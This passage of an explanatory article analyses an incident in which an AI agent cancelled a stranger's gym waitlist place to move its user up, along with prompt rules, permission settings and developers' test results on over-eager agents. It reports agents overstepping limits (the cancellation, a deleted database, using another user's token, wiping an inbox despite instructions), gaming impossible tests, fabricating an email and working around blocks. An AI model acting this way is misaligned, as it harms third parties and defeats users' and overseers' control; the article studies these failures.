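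### A rule to add to every prompt

Graham Barlow, TechRadar's senior editor for AI, proposed a remedy in an opinion column, *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, on the day the ABC published its story. He retells the ABC's report and describes no test of his own, though the first-person headline could suggest that he had tried this himself. Barlow writes that Bird asked whether he could be moved up, but the headline puts "move me to the top of the list" in quotation marks, as if Bird had given an order.

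Barlow argues that agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating". People know that getting someone into a class does not include kicking somebody else off the waitlist, and he thinks users may have to spell this out for an agent. He now plans to add a short rule to his prompts. Each of its clauses would have covered at least one step of the gym incident:

| Clause | What it would have covered | Possible gap |
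|---|---|---|
| "using only the normal options available to an ordinary user" | The early booking and the cancellation, since the app apparently offered neither | The app uses the same API, so an agent might count direct requests as normal |
| "Do not bypass restrictions" | The early booking | An agent might assume that any date the server accepts is allowed |
| "exploit vulnerabilities" | The cancellation, and probably the early booking | An agent might not count a "test" as exploitation |
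| "alter another person's booking or account" | The cancellation | Very little |
| "take any irreversible action without asking me first" | The cancellation | The agent must know in advance that it cannot undo the action |

The fourth clause is the clearest because it describes exactly what went wrong. Barlow could write it because he had read about the incident. Before August, few people would have thought to forbid an agent from altering a stranger's gym booking. An agent that handles email or shopping would also need different prohibitions.

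The last clause might not have stopped Bird's agent, which may not have known beforehand that the cancellation was irreversible. It reported that it could not restore the stranger's place only after trying to do so. The clause is also ambiguous, because "without asking me first" could apply only to irreversible actions or to everything on the list. If it applies to everything, the agent could have cancelled the stranger's place with Bird's agreement, even though the place was not his to give up.

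The rule also begins with "Accomplish this task", which would have turned Bird's ambiguous question into an order. A better addition to a question like his would be "Don't change anything yet. Tell me what the options are."

An agent that obeyed Barlow's rule would not have cancelled the place, but Barlow doesn't promise that an agent would obey it. He writes that one more sentence will not solve the wider problem and that AI companies need to build their own safeguards.

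He offers no measurement of the rule's effect. Running the same agent with and without the rule in Aikido's imitation gym would be a good way to get one. That test would need more than a handful of runs, because the agent cancelled another member's booking in only two of Aikido's ten. If the true rate is one in five, an agent given a useless rule would still complete ten runs without a cancellation about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). That chance falls below 5 percent only at 14 runs.

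Some evidence supports Barlow's premise that agents don't supply the unspoken limits themselves. TechFinitive's *You wouldn't give a graduate the keys to the office*, an opinion piece by Katie Swannell-Gibbs of the automation company Enate, cites a study by UC Riverside, Microsoft and NVIDIA. In the study, nine leading models tested as agents completed dangerous or irrational tasks 80 percent of the time. That figure measures what agents do when a task itself calls for caution, not how much a written prohibition would help.

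### Agents that had been told not to

Summer Yue's agent acted without permission even though she had given it the kind of instruction that Bird's question lacked. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began wiping the inbox anyway. She told it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to the computer and shut down the processes herself.

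Commenters soon offered an explanation, which Tom's Hardware accepts. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation and its attached material outgrow this window, the agent software compresses the older parts, and details can disappear. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this. Her instruction was part of the chat, so the software compressed it too, while the agent carried on with the main task.

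Bird's exchange about the waitlist was probably much shorter, and a rule in the same message would most likely have survived. The danger is greater for a user who states a rule once and relies on it for weeks. According to OpenClaw's security page in May, the software put all of a user's direct messages into one continuing session by default, so a chat about gym classes might share its history with a chat about email. Barlow's plan to repeat the rule in every prompt guards against this if the user remembers to do it.

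Yue's agent afterwards promised to save her instruction in a memory file, which survives compression. That is a better place for a standing rule than the chat, but the model may still not follow what it reads there. Commenters also told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which the user triggers by sending just the word "stop". Unlike her longer messages, that command doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

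The other well-known case had a worse result. In April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the working database of a company called PocketOS and all its backups. TechFinitive reports that this took nine seconds and a single API request. When asked why, the agent replied that it had violated every safety rule it had been given.

This account is second-hand, and Enate sells software for supervising agents. The admission, like the gym agent's apology, is also poor evidence of what caused the deletion. If the account is accurate, the rules were in place but did not prevent the deletion. The agent's access also let one request delete both the data and its backups. Narrower access would have saved the backups even if the model ignored its instructions.

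Both cases show that a written rule can fail when it is needed. They can't be used to estimate how often agents break explicit rules, because nobody reports the times an agent leaves an inbox intact. OpenClaw's security page calls such rules "soft guidance only" when discussing attackers who hide instructions in emails or web pages, but the description applies equally well to an agent that loses track of its user's wishes.

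Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agent safety, argues more generally in *Agent Safety is a Box* that careful prompting helps agents succeed but isn't enough to make them safe. People use agents for their ability to find ways around obstacles, but that flexibility also makes it hard to guarantee what agents won't do. He would put the limits outside the agent, in ordinary software that checks each action before it takes effect. His employer sells software of this kind, but his argument doesn't depend on which product a user chooses.

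### What a login lets an agent do

The agent needed access to Bird's gym account to book classes for him. A login token identifies the account, but it doesn't normally show the purpose of a request or whether a person or a program wrote it. The agent could attach the same token to a request for the timetable, a booking or a cancellation, even if the request wasn't part of the task Bird had in mind.

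The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its job requires. For the gym agent, this might mean a token that could only book and cancel Bird's own classes. Some online services let users create restricted tokens for other programs, but none of the accounts mentions one here. The provider's server would also have to enforce the restriction, and it had apparently failed to enforce a more basic rule.

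Bird had more control over his own computer. OpenClaw's security page recommends starting with the smallest access that works and widening it gradually. It also warns that a model controlling a browser can use any account logged in there, and advises users to give the agent a separate browser profile. A separate profile is sensible for someone who, like Bird, also lets the agent handle his email. It would have kept the agent out of other accounts, but it would not have stopped the agent from misusing the gym account, which it needed for the job.

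### OpenClaw's settings

OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes three controls. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's tools can run without reaching the rest of the computer. Tool policy determines which tools the agent has. "Elevated" mode lets commands run outside the sandbox when the user allows it.

For commands that run directly on the user's computer, there is a further setting with five modes. As described in OpenClaw's *Permission modes* in late November 2026, they work like this:

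| Mode | Commands on the approved list | All other commands |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Do not run | Do not run |
| Allowlist | Run | Do not run |
| Ask | Run | Wait for a person's decision |
| Auto | Run | Go to an AI reviewer, which can allow, refuse or ask a person |
| Full | Run | Run |

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default setting, "full", lets an agent on the user's own computer run any command without asking. Commands in a sandbox are blocked by default, but the user has to set up the sandbox first. The "full" default was also in place in May, when the security page called it "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience.

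OpenClaw's *Security* nevertheless claims "conservative defaults". The defaults it lists mostly concern who can reach the agent. For instance, a stranger who messages it receives only a pairing code. These defaults protect the owner from outsiders, but they would not have protected the person at the front of the gym's waitlist, whom the agent harmed while working for its owner.

None of the published accounts gives Bird's settings. He wrote that he gave the agent permission to act for him inside a real system, and the cancellation evidently went ahead without his approval. That fits the default settings, but he could also have used a stricter mode that didn't cover the tool the agent used.

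Shafiabady criticised OpenClaw for giving a model tools, API access and browsing "without strong guardrails or a robust alignment layer". The documentation partly supports her point about guardrails. OpenClaw has quite detailed controls, but those that limit commands do little for a user who keeps the default settings.

Steinberger's reply that any harness could have done this is true, but harnesses capable of the same action may differ in whether they require the user's approval first. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programmers, has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists as "bypassPermissions". In that mode, the same model could presumably have sent the same cancellation. Claude Code also has a mode in which the user reviews every action, which is named "default" in the settings.

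The two tools differ because a programmer using Claude Code is often at the keyboard and can answer a prompt. People use OpenClaw to hand over chores from a phone, and it would be of little use to them if it needed permission for every step.

Kay of Illumio told Information Age that security can no longer depend "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate", and that anyone running a model, at home as well as at work, needs safeguards and monitoring that are independent of it. Illumio sells such safeguards, but the Yue and PocketOS cases support him, because in both the agent had the right instructions and did the damage anyway.

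### Why the controls are hard to aim

An independent safeguard has to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and this is difficult at a gym. Take the invented members Dana and Omar again, where 7302 is the number of Omar's waitlist place. Dana's agent might run these two commands, with `send` standing in for whatever program it uses:

```
send gym-api 'query { timetable { class time } }'
send gym-api 'mutation { cancelReservation(id: 7302) { status } }'
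```

The first command reads the timetable and the second removes Omar from the waitlist. Both use the same program and go to the same server. If Dana has approved `send` by name, both run.

OpenClaw's *Policy as code* acknowledges that its tool policy filters tools by name, not by what they do. If a user blocks the file-writing tool but allows shell commands, the agent can still write files with a command. Network limits can have the same weakness. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* describes an add-on that blocks servers outside an approved list until the operator allows them. Bird would have had to allow the gym's server for the agent to book anything, and the cancellation would then have gone to an allowed server.

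OpenClaw allows finer control over commands. A user can approve a program only for certain arguments, which are the words that follow its name. Answering a prompt with "always allow" approves only that exact command in that folder. Under either rule, Dana's approval of the timetable request would not extend to the cancellation, and in "ask" mode the agent would have to wait for her approval. These rules apply only to requests sent as commands, so an agent that cancelled the booking through its browser tool might never trigger a prompt.

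Brooker's approach avoids the problem by giving the agent narrower tools. His example is a customer service agent that can issue refunds only below $500, a limit that the surrounding software enforces whatever the model generates. For the gym, a tool could book a class for Bird within the permitted window and do nothing else. The agent would also have to lose its shell and open internet access, or it could bypass the tool. But somebody would have to write the tool, and the result would be closer to an ordinary booking script than to the versatile assistant Bird wanted.

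### Asking a person first

Official advice in Australia relies heavily on human approval. In its notice of 11 August, ASD links the gym case to specification gaming, in which a system achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. ASD lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make unsafe actions more likely. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person review and approve their actions, especially where other services or users are involved.

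The advice about tasks would not have helped Bird, because booking a gym class is about as low-risk and non-sensitive as a task can be. The risk came from what the agent was able to do while booking it. The advice about approval fits much better, since the cancellation involved both an outside service and another user.

The notice draws on ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with international partners. The guidance's chapter on risks begins with privileges. ASD published it on 1 May, after the gym incident, and addressed it to government, critical infrastructure and industry, so Bird could hardly have followed it. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Cancelling a gym waitlist place might not have counted as high-impact, because it mattered to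 one person and would look trivial on any company's list of such actions.

A clear prompt would probably have prevented the cancellation. If the agent had asked, "Shall I cancel the booking of the person in first place?", Bird would very likely have refused, judging by his alarm and his attempt to undo the cancellation. But approval prompts are often less clear. OpenClaw prompts users to approve commands, so Bird might have seen something like the second line of Dana's example. The head of AI at a software company would notice the word "cancel" and might wonder whose reservation it was, but many other users would not. If the agent had put the request inside a script, the prompt might have shown little more than the script's name.

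The number of approval prompts matters too. An agent exploring an unfamiliar API may run dozens of commands, most of them harmless, and a user who has approved twenty in a row may not read the next one closely. OpenClaw's blog post *Safer Than YOLO* describes asking a person first as "noisy for busy agents" and introduces the "auto" mode to reduce the interruptions. This is evidence that prompts annoy people, but it doesn't show that people approve them unread. The post gives no figures on how often users refuse a request or how long they look at it.

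In "Auto" mode, a second AI model does some of the reviewing that a person would otherwise do. According to the post, this reviewer sees the command, its arguments, the folder it runs in and some technical details. None of that would show who owns reservation 7302. A cautious reviewer might still refer any cancellation to the user, and the post says that uncertain cases go to a person. The mode is optional, and the developers left the default unchanged.

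A user's approval, even if perfectly informed, protects the user from unwanted actions, but it protects a third party only if the user cares about that person's interests. A less scrupulous gym member could read the prompt carefully and still tap "allow".

### Bird's case for broad permissions

Bird has never argued that he should have locked the agent down. In his April post, he contrasted agents that can act on a user's computer with "copilots", useful but bounded assistants that mostly make suggestions. He wrote that people usually have to give an agent fairly generous permissions to get real value from it. These gave him power, but also "blast radius", engineers' term for how far the damage spreads when something fails. He called this a tradeoff and wanted people to be more honest about it, but concluded, "I still think the permissions are worth granting."

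Much of this view is reasonable, but restricting an agent enough to prevent anything unexpected would probably also keep it from saving its user much work. The hardened settings that OpenClaw's security page offered in May turned off shell commands, file access and automation. With those settings, Bird's agent could still have discussed gym classes but would have been poorly equipped to book them.

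The argument is less convincing about who bears the harm. Bird wrote as someone weighing an agent's benefits against its risks, but he got the benefits and a stranger lost their waitlist place. A user deciding alone will tend to grant an agent more access than the people around him would choose. Bird's post left out the cancellation, so its readers could not weigh that harm either.

Bird also had options between full access and none. A small program between the agent and the gym's server could have let GraphQL queries through, since they only read information, and held each mutation until he approved it in plain words. The program would have had to keep the login token itself so that the agent couldn't bypass it. The agent could then have read the timetable without asking him, and he would have approved perhaps one request for each class he booked.

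## The view that the AI model was at fault

People who blame the model argue that it was best placed to prevent the cancellation, and that a well-trained model would have stopped without a rule in the prompt telling it to. Only the model had all the relevant information at once: what Bird wanted, what the request would do, and that the reservation belonged to somebody else. The gym's server received a login token and a reservation number. An approval prompt, if Bird's setup had used one, would have shown him a line of code.

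Users leave out details and expect agents to supply them, which supports this view. The joint guidance from ASD and its partner agencies lists "accomplishing underspecified objectives" among the things that set agents apart from earlier systems. Someone who sends an assistant to buy theatre tickets doesn't add that the assistant must not tear up other people's tickets. An agent that fills in the technical details but not these ordinary limits has done only part of the job.

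It would also have taken very little effort to ask Bird first. The class was still some days away, he was reading his messages, and the possible gain was a better place on a waitlist. Kay, who divided the responsibility three ways, also told Information Age that organisations building models and agents must make sure they are fit for release. Bird made a similar point about AI in general in his April post, writing that "Alignment is not a decorative layer you add after the fact."

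### The genie and the loophole

Shafiabady called the case a "textbook alignment failure" but did not think the agent was malicious. In her view, a model that has tools and can plan several steps ahead can easily pursue a goal by methods its user never considered.

Schneier compared the agent to a genie, writing that he had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks on "AI genies" and that it had now happened. In folk tales, a genie grants a wish literally and ignores everything the wisher assumed. Making the wish longer is a poor remedy, because nobody can list every unwanted way of granting it.

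The genie comparison fits this case only loosely. A genie delivers exactly what the wisher asked for, but Bird asked about first place and got third. The victim in such tales is usually the wisher, but here it was a stranger. Schneier expects AIs to find and exploit any vulnerability, and he called for better cyber defence, but he drew no conclusion about how companies should train models.

ASD's diagnosis was specification gaming, in which an agent meets a goal but defeats its purpose. The example in its joint guidance is an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. The agent might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart, which would increase uptime but make the system less safe.

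ASD wrote in its notice on the gym case that the removal "achieved the task the user requested in an unintended way". This slightly overstates the agent's success, since it moved Bird up only one place, not to the top. But ASD identified the main problem, which is that the agent treated a higher position on the list as progress and gave too little weight to how it achieved it.

### How training can reward a loophole

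Developers can produce this behaviour unintentionally. After a model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, called the reward, can include only what the developers managed to measure.

Suppose developers train an agent in a simulated gym. The user is first on the waitlist for a full class. The reward is 1 if the user gets into the class and 0 otherwise. The agent can wait for somebody to drop out, which works 10 percent of the time, or cancel another member's booking, which works 90 percent of the time. At first, it cancels a booking in 20 of every 1,000 attempts.

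In one simple form of training, the developers keep the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. The 20 cancellations produce 18 successes, and the 980 attempts at waiting produce 98. Cancellations therefore make up 18 of the 116 examples, or 15.5 percent. If the model copies that mix exactly, it cancels in 155 of the next 1,000 attempts, and the process repeats:

| Round | Cancellations per 1,000 attempts | Successes by cancelling | Successes by waiting | Cancellations as a share of successes |
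|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 155 | 140 | 84 | 62% |
| 3 | 623 | 561 | 38 | 94% |

After three rounds, the agent would cancel somebody's booking in about 94% of attempts. The reward is based on the user getting a place in the class, with no deduction for the member who loses one. If the developers subtracted 2 points for each member removed, a successful cancellation would score −1. They would then discard it instead of using it as an example, and the agent would gradually stop cancelling other people's bookings.

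Real training is more mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, the training used feedback from both people and AI models to make it "helpful, honest, and harmless". Some of the feedback therefore penalised harm. But graders can penalise only the harm they notice, and a report that the user is now booked may not mention that someone else lost their place.

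The model also need not have trained on gym bookings, because a habit of treating each obstacle as something to get around could carry over from programming tasks. Anthropic had another model summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training, and over-eager behaviour was among the most common concerns. This shows that the behaviour occurred during training, but not that a reward caused it. Anthropic also cautioned that many of these behaviours were still changing at that stage.

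### A test on a stranger

The agent sent the cancellation to test for the flaw, so it cannot have been certain that the flaw existed. It could have told Bird what it suspected or asked him first.

The agent could also have experimented by cancelling Bird's own place in another queue and trying to rejoin. This would probably have shown that a member who rejoins goes to the back, and the agent would then have known, before it cancelled anyone else's place, that it could not simply restore it. The experiment would not have revealed the missing ownership check, because Bird was entitled to cancel his own place.

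The agent's own message doesn't fit well with calling the cancellation a test, which makes it sound like a way of gathering information and makes the stranger's loss sound accidental. Right after reporting that the cancellation had gone through, the agent told Bird that he had moved from fourth to third "already". It counted the result of the test as progress on his request, so the same action was both the experiment and the first step of the plan.

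The choice of person doesn't point to a careful test either, since cancelling the place of any of the three people ahead of Bird would have revealed the flaw equally well. The agent may have chosen the person in first place simply because that entry came first in the server's reply.

Other accounts have also repeated the agent's explanation that it was testing, as if this were an established fact about why it acted. The AI Incident Database entry describes the agent as removing a member "while testing the capability", and the ABC passage on Schneier's blog says it did so "as part of the testing of its capabilities".

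The word may still be a clue to what went wrong. Programmers test code by running it, and a failed run on a practice system harms nobody. A reader of Schneier's blog described an agent as a cycle of writing code, testing it and adapting it until something works. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was also more thorough than its predecessor at checking its assumptions in programming tasks. Such checking is usually a strength, but it may do damage if the model checks a suspicion by running a command on a live system. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody has published the steps that led to the cancellation.

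The Next Web observed that the apology keeps the same framing, expressing regret for the method but not the act. That regret has some merit, because a dry run would have spared the stranger. But a successful dry run would have shown only that Bird was able to remove the people ahead of him, not that it was right to do so.

It also leaves out the person who lost the place. An assistant concerned about that person might have suggested that Bird ask the gym's staff to restore the entry, but the published messages contain no such suggestion. The agent ruled out further removals only after Bird objected to the first.

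### What Anthropic had found by February

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, weeks before the gym incident. The company reported in the system card that the model was at times "overly agentic" in programming and computer use, taking risky actions without asking permission. It defined this behaviour as taking unapproved actions to solve problems in ways the user did not intend. This definition fits the gym case better than specification gaming does, because it doesn't require the agent to have achieved the goal.

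Some of the evidence came from Anthropic's staff, who used unfinished versions of the model for ordinary work and reported anything that surprised them. In one case, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the employee to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token, and used it despite being aware that the token belonged to a different user.

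This is the closest parallel to the gym case. In both, the model met an obstacle, found a technical way around it that involved someone else's account or booking, and went ahead without asking. In another case, the model used a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for another purpose would be fired. In a third, the model shut down all of the user's processes on the system because it believed that one it had started was broken.

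Staff reports show that such incidents happened but not how often. Anthropic also had an AI monitor review about 10 percent of the model's actions in Claude Code during this period. The monitor found occasional incidents of the same kinds and nothing more serious.

In one controlled test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 programming tasks that were impossible to complete. The model could either conclude that a task was impossible and give up, or cheat to make it look solved. With minimal instructions, it cheated in 50 percent of cases. When told to say if a task was unreasonable and not to write code that merely matched the tests, it cheated in 23 percent. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, cheated more often, in 55 and 35 percent of cases respectively.

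A second test covered work through a graphical interface, where the model operates windows and buttons as a person would. Anthropic altered the computer environment so that the intended solution could not work, then checked whether the model asked for help or worked around the problem on its own. Opus 4.6 worked around it more often than earlier models and, unlike them, continued to do so even when its instructions discouraged it.

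The examples vary in how closely they resemble the gym case. When the model had to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes made one up and sent it. When a web page was broken, it often worked around it by running its own code or using an accidentally exposed API, although its instructions restricted it to the graphical interface. Bird's agent did something similar when it sent requests that the gym's app didn't offer.

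*Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of Anthropic's later system card for Mythos Preview, puts the older model's rate of such hacking in graphical tasks at 24 percent under neutral instructions. It also lists a rate of 8.2 percent for "destructive production actions", meaning damage to systems in live use. For programming tasks, it puts the hacking rate at 45 percent without an instruction against hacking and 37.5 percent with one. If these figures come from a test similar to February's, an explicit prohibition helped Opus 4.6 less than the earlier numbers suggest.

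Some of the February results favour the model. In more than a hundred realistic programming scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions, such as overwriting a colleague's work. In the graphical tests, it was slightly less likely to take the most blatant opportunities to cheat. Anthropic concluded that none of the problems was serious enough to affect its decision to release the model.

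It is unclear which results best predict how an agent would treat a gym's waitlist. An agent that sends requests to an API works more like a programmer than like someone clicking buttons, so the reassuring programming results may be more relevant. But those scenarios mostly involved the user's own files or a team's shared code, and a gym's waitlist doesn't belong to the user or their team.

Anthropic also wrote that better prompts could fix part of the problem in programming, and that it had changed Claude Code accordingly. Bird was using OpenClaw, which would have had similar changes only if its own developers made them. A correction to the model would have reached users of both programs. This is a good argument for treating the tendency as a fault in the model, even if other fixes are easier.

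### The standard Anthropic sets for Claude

In January 2026, shortly before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character and conduct it wants from its models. In it, the company asks Claude to be "genuinely helpful" to the people it works for and to society, while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive".

The constitution distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows, in this case Bird, from those whose interests it should only take into account, such as the stranger on the waitlist. When the two conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what the client orders but follows the safety codes that protect others.

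It also holds Claude to a stricter standard for things it does without being asked than for things a user requests, and it generally treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that another person freely chooses to cause with Claude's help. If the agent had explained the flaw and left Bird to cancel the place himself, it would have helped him do harm. Instead, the agent sent the cancellation request itself, and Bird had never mentioned cancelling anyone's place.

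The cancellation was a failure by Anthropic's own standard. If Bird's question amounted to an instruction, the standard would relax somewhat, but the harm would still have been direct, and a contractor is expected to follow the safety code even under an explicit order.

Anthropic checks its models against this standard, though the checks in the February system card mostly tested for other problems. In one, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 rate a large sample of conversations from the Claude website and app for how well they followed the constitution. It then picked out seven common kinds of problem, including invented facts, needless hostility and false claims to have finished a task. None of the seven involved harming an outsider through an unrequested action, which a model has few chances to do in an ordinary chat.

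### Replies on the model's behalf

Defenders of the model can point out that it described the flaw to Bird, identified the place it had cancelled, and admitted that it could not restore that place. ASD and its partners warn that some agents may instead conceal the vulnerabilities they find or misrepresent their own actions. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had also sometimes falsified results when a tool failed, so Bird could not take an accurate report of a failed repair for granted.

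The agent's openness was useful because without it, Bird might have thought that somebody had dropped out, and neither he nor the provider would have learned of the flaw. But the agent reported the cancellation only afterwards, and as good news, so Bird could object to the harm but had no chance to prevent it.

Another reply is that the agent had no hidden aim. Everything it reportedly did served Bird's request, and Anthropic reviewed the training transcripts and found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising behaviour that was unrelated to the task. This is a good answer to anyone who sees the incident as an AI turning against people, but a weak one to the charge of over-eagerness, which is that the agent was too devoted to the user's task.

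The hardest objection to answer is that Bird asked for something that would necessarily disadvantage other members. If he was really giving an order, the fault begins with him.

That would excuse the agent for considering the idea, but not for carrying it out. People often ask for things without realising what they would involve. A receptionist whose friend asks to move up a queue can say that three people are ahead, and most friends will drop the request. Bird's reaction suggests he would have dropped it too. A model able to find the flaw should also have been able to recognise that the only method it had found meant cancelling another member's place, and to tell him so.

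Steinberger offered a different defence, telling Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies will "usually reject" such behaviour. If he is right, his defence applies more to newer models than to this one, because it implies that better training could have prevented the cancellation.

### What one conversation can reveal

The published messages, if genuine, show that Opus 4.6 could cancel a stranger's place without being told to, at least once, in one setup. A claim about the model's dispositions is broader because it concerns how often the model would do this across many users and wordings of the request.

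One conversation is not enough to estimate that rate, and this one became public because it went wrong. Models also generate text partly at random, so the same message can lead to a cancellation one time and a polite question another.

Aikido's reconstruction provides limited evidence of how often the agent behaves this way. According to TechRepublic, its ten conversations contained 1,130 messages and tool calls, and the agent got past the booking limit after the user's first message in five of them. The agent made cancellations in two of the ten runs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The researchers had also switched off the model's "thinking", so it did not write out extended reasoning before acting. They expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals. Nobody has reported which setting Bird used.

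The reconstruction also shows that the apology is weak evidence of whether the model recognises the moral problem. According to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026), the model expressed regret about the ethical breach itself in one run, whereas in Bird's transcript the same model regretted its method. Bird's transcript alone would suggest that the model cannot recognise the moral problem, but Aikido's suggests that it can, at least after the fact.

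Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 used about 100,000 queries built around some 750 scenarios, and the company warned that the audit was bound to miss some very rare failures. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would have less than a one in ten chance of appearing in an audit of that size. Anthropic also said that its average scores cannot reliably distinguish erratic behaviour from a consistent tendency.

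For this reason, the case against the model rests more on the February findings than on the gym incident. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own offices and in controlled tests, and it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fault. The gym incident adds an example of harm to a member of the public.

The transcript also doesn't show how much of the agent's behavior came from the model. OpenClaw adds its own instructions and stored memories to whatever the user types, and Bird may have told his agent weeks earlier to be persistent. To measure the model's effect, researchers would have to keep the server, the instructions and the user's messages the same and change only the model.

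## Whether newer models still work around restrictions

Such a comparison would also test Steinberger's claim that the latest models usually reject such behaviour. He made the claim to Information Age in August and noted that the reports did not specify the model, so he may not have known that it was Opus 4.6, which was then six months old. Axios, by contrast, treated the gym case as a small example of a hazard that will grow as billions of agents begin acting for people.

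The Aikido runs described earlier all used Opus 4.6, so they cannot settle the disagreement. The evidence on newer models comes from their developers' tests, which use different tasks, and from real break-ins, most of which happened while somebody was testing a model's hacking skills.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a few weeks after Steinberger's remark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several situations where an agent could exceed its authority:

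| Situation | What counted as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model has just blocked a command | Retrying the command or evading the block | 5% | 0% |
| The agent has met a warning, such as an "access denied" error | Looking for another way to do the task | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target | Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
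| Office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The test with warnings is the closest match to the early bookings because it measures whether an agent stops at a barrier or looks for a way around it. Sol looked for a way around in most runs, so Steinberger's claim doesn't fit Sol well. The claim fits Astra much better, although nearly one in five of its runs still ended in a workaround. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off outside controls that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained Astra on these cases.

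The cancellation was a different problem because the server didn't block it. To stop, the agent would have had to respect a limit that nobody had stated. OpenAI's hacking exercise tests something similar. The company chose unusually hard problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a system that Astra had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked that system, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3 percent of runs. OpenAI warns that this covers only two planted services in one kind of exercise. The services also belonged to nobody outside the test, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra treats a stranger's interests.

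The office tests involved email, messaging, web browsing and sales software, and every task could be completed safely. Unauthorised transactions were the most common failure for both models, at 38 percent for Sol and 6.8 percent for Astra. Destructive actions fell from 2.9 percent with Sol to none with Astra. OpenAI then repeated the tests with a written policy on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut Sol's overall failure rate from 18.8 to 8 percent, but Astra's only from 3.4 to 3 percent. Written rules like those Barlow recommended may therefore matter most for models that are bad at inferring limits on their own.

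OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. It let each model produce the next step, with another AI model simulating the tools, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags (0.063 percent of tasks) for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and Sol received 73 (0.135 percent). Less serious flags were much more common, at 13.6 percent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 percent for Sol. Flags for searching for login credentials were more frequent with Astra.

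In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to add fake members to a practice workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it wrote the memberships directly into the database without asking. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to over-eagerness and a tendency to assume that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. Both explanations are consistent with what Bird's agent did.

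OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in programming tasks. The company's next release was better in this respect, so a user can't infer an agent's restraint from its version number.

### What one sentence can change

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated every outside system, so no real systems were at risk. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

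Barlow's proposal lacked this kind of measurement. The result supports it, since a clearer limit made the behaviour about 30 times rarer. But the testers, like Barlow, already knew which act they wanted to prevent.

The institute also found that Astra often considered what the exercise allowed and then went beyond it. It frequently asked for permission (81 percent), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent), in some cases after recognising that they were automated.

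### Claude models after Opus 4.6

Anthropic's newer models include Opus, the line that Bird used, and the more powerful Fable and Mythos. Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cyber security and biology, and anyone can use it, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

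In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic ranked the model's behaviour as roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.6. The ranking covers behaviour in general, though, and Anthropic added that Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions while carrying them out, so teaching a model to recognise transgressions may not be enough to prevent them.

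Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Opus 5's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The model made all of these attempts in pursuit of the user's task. They occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5.

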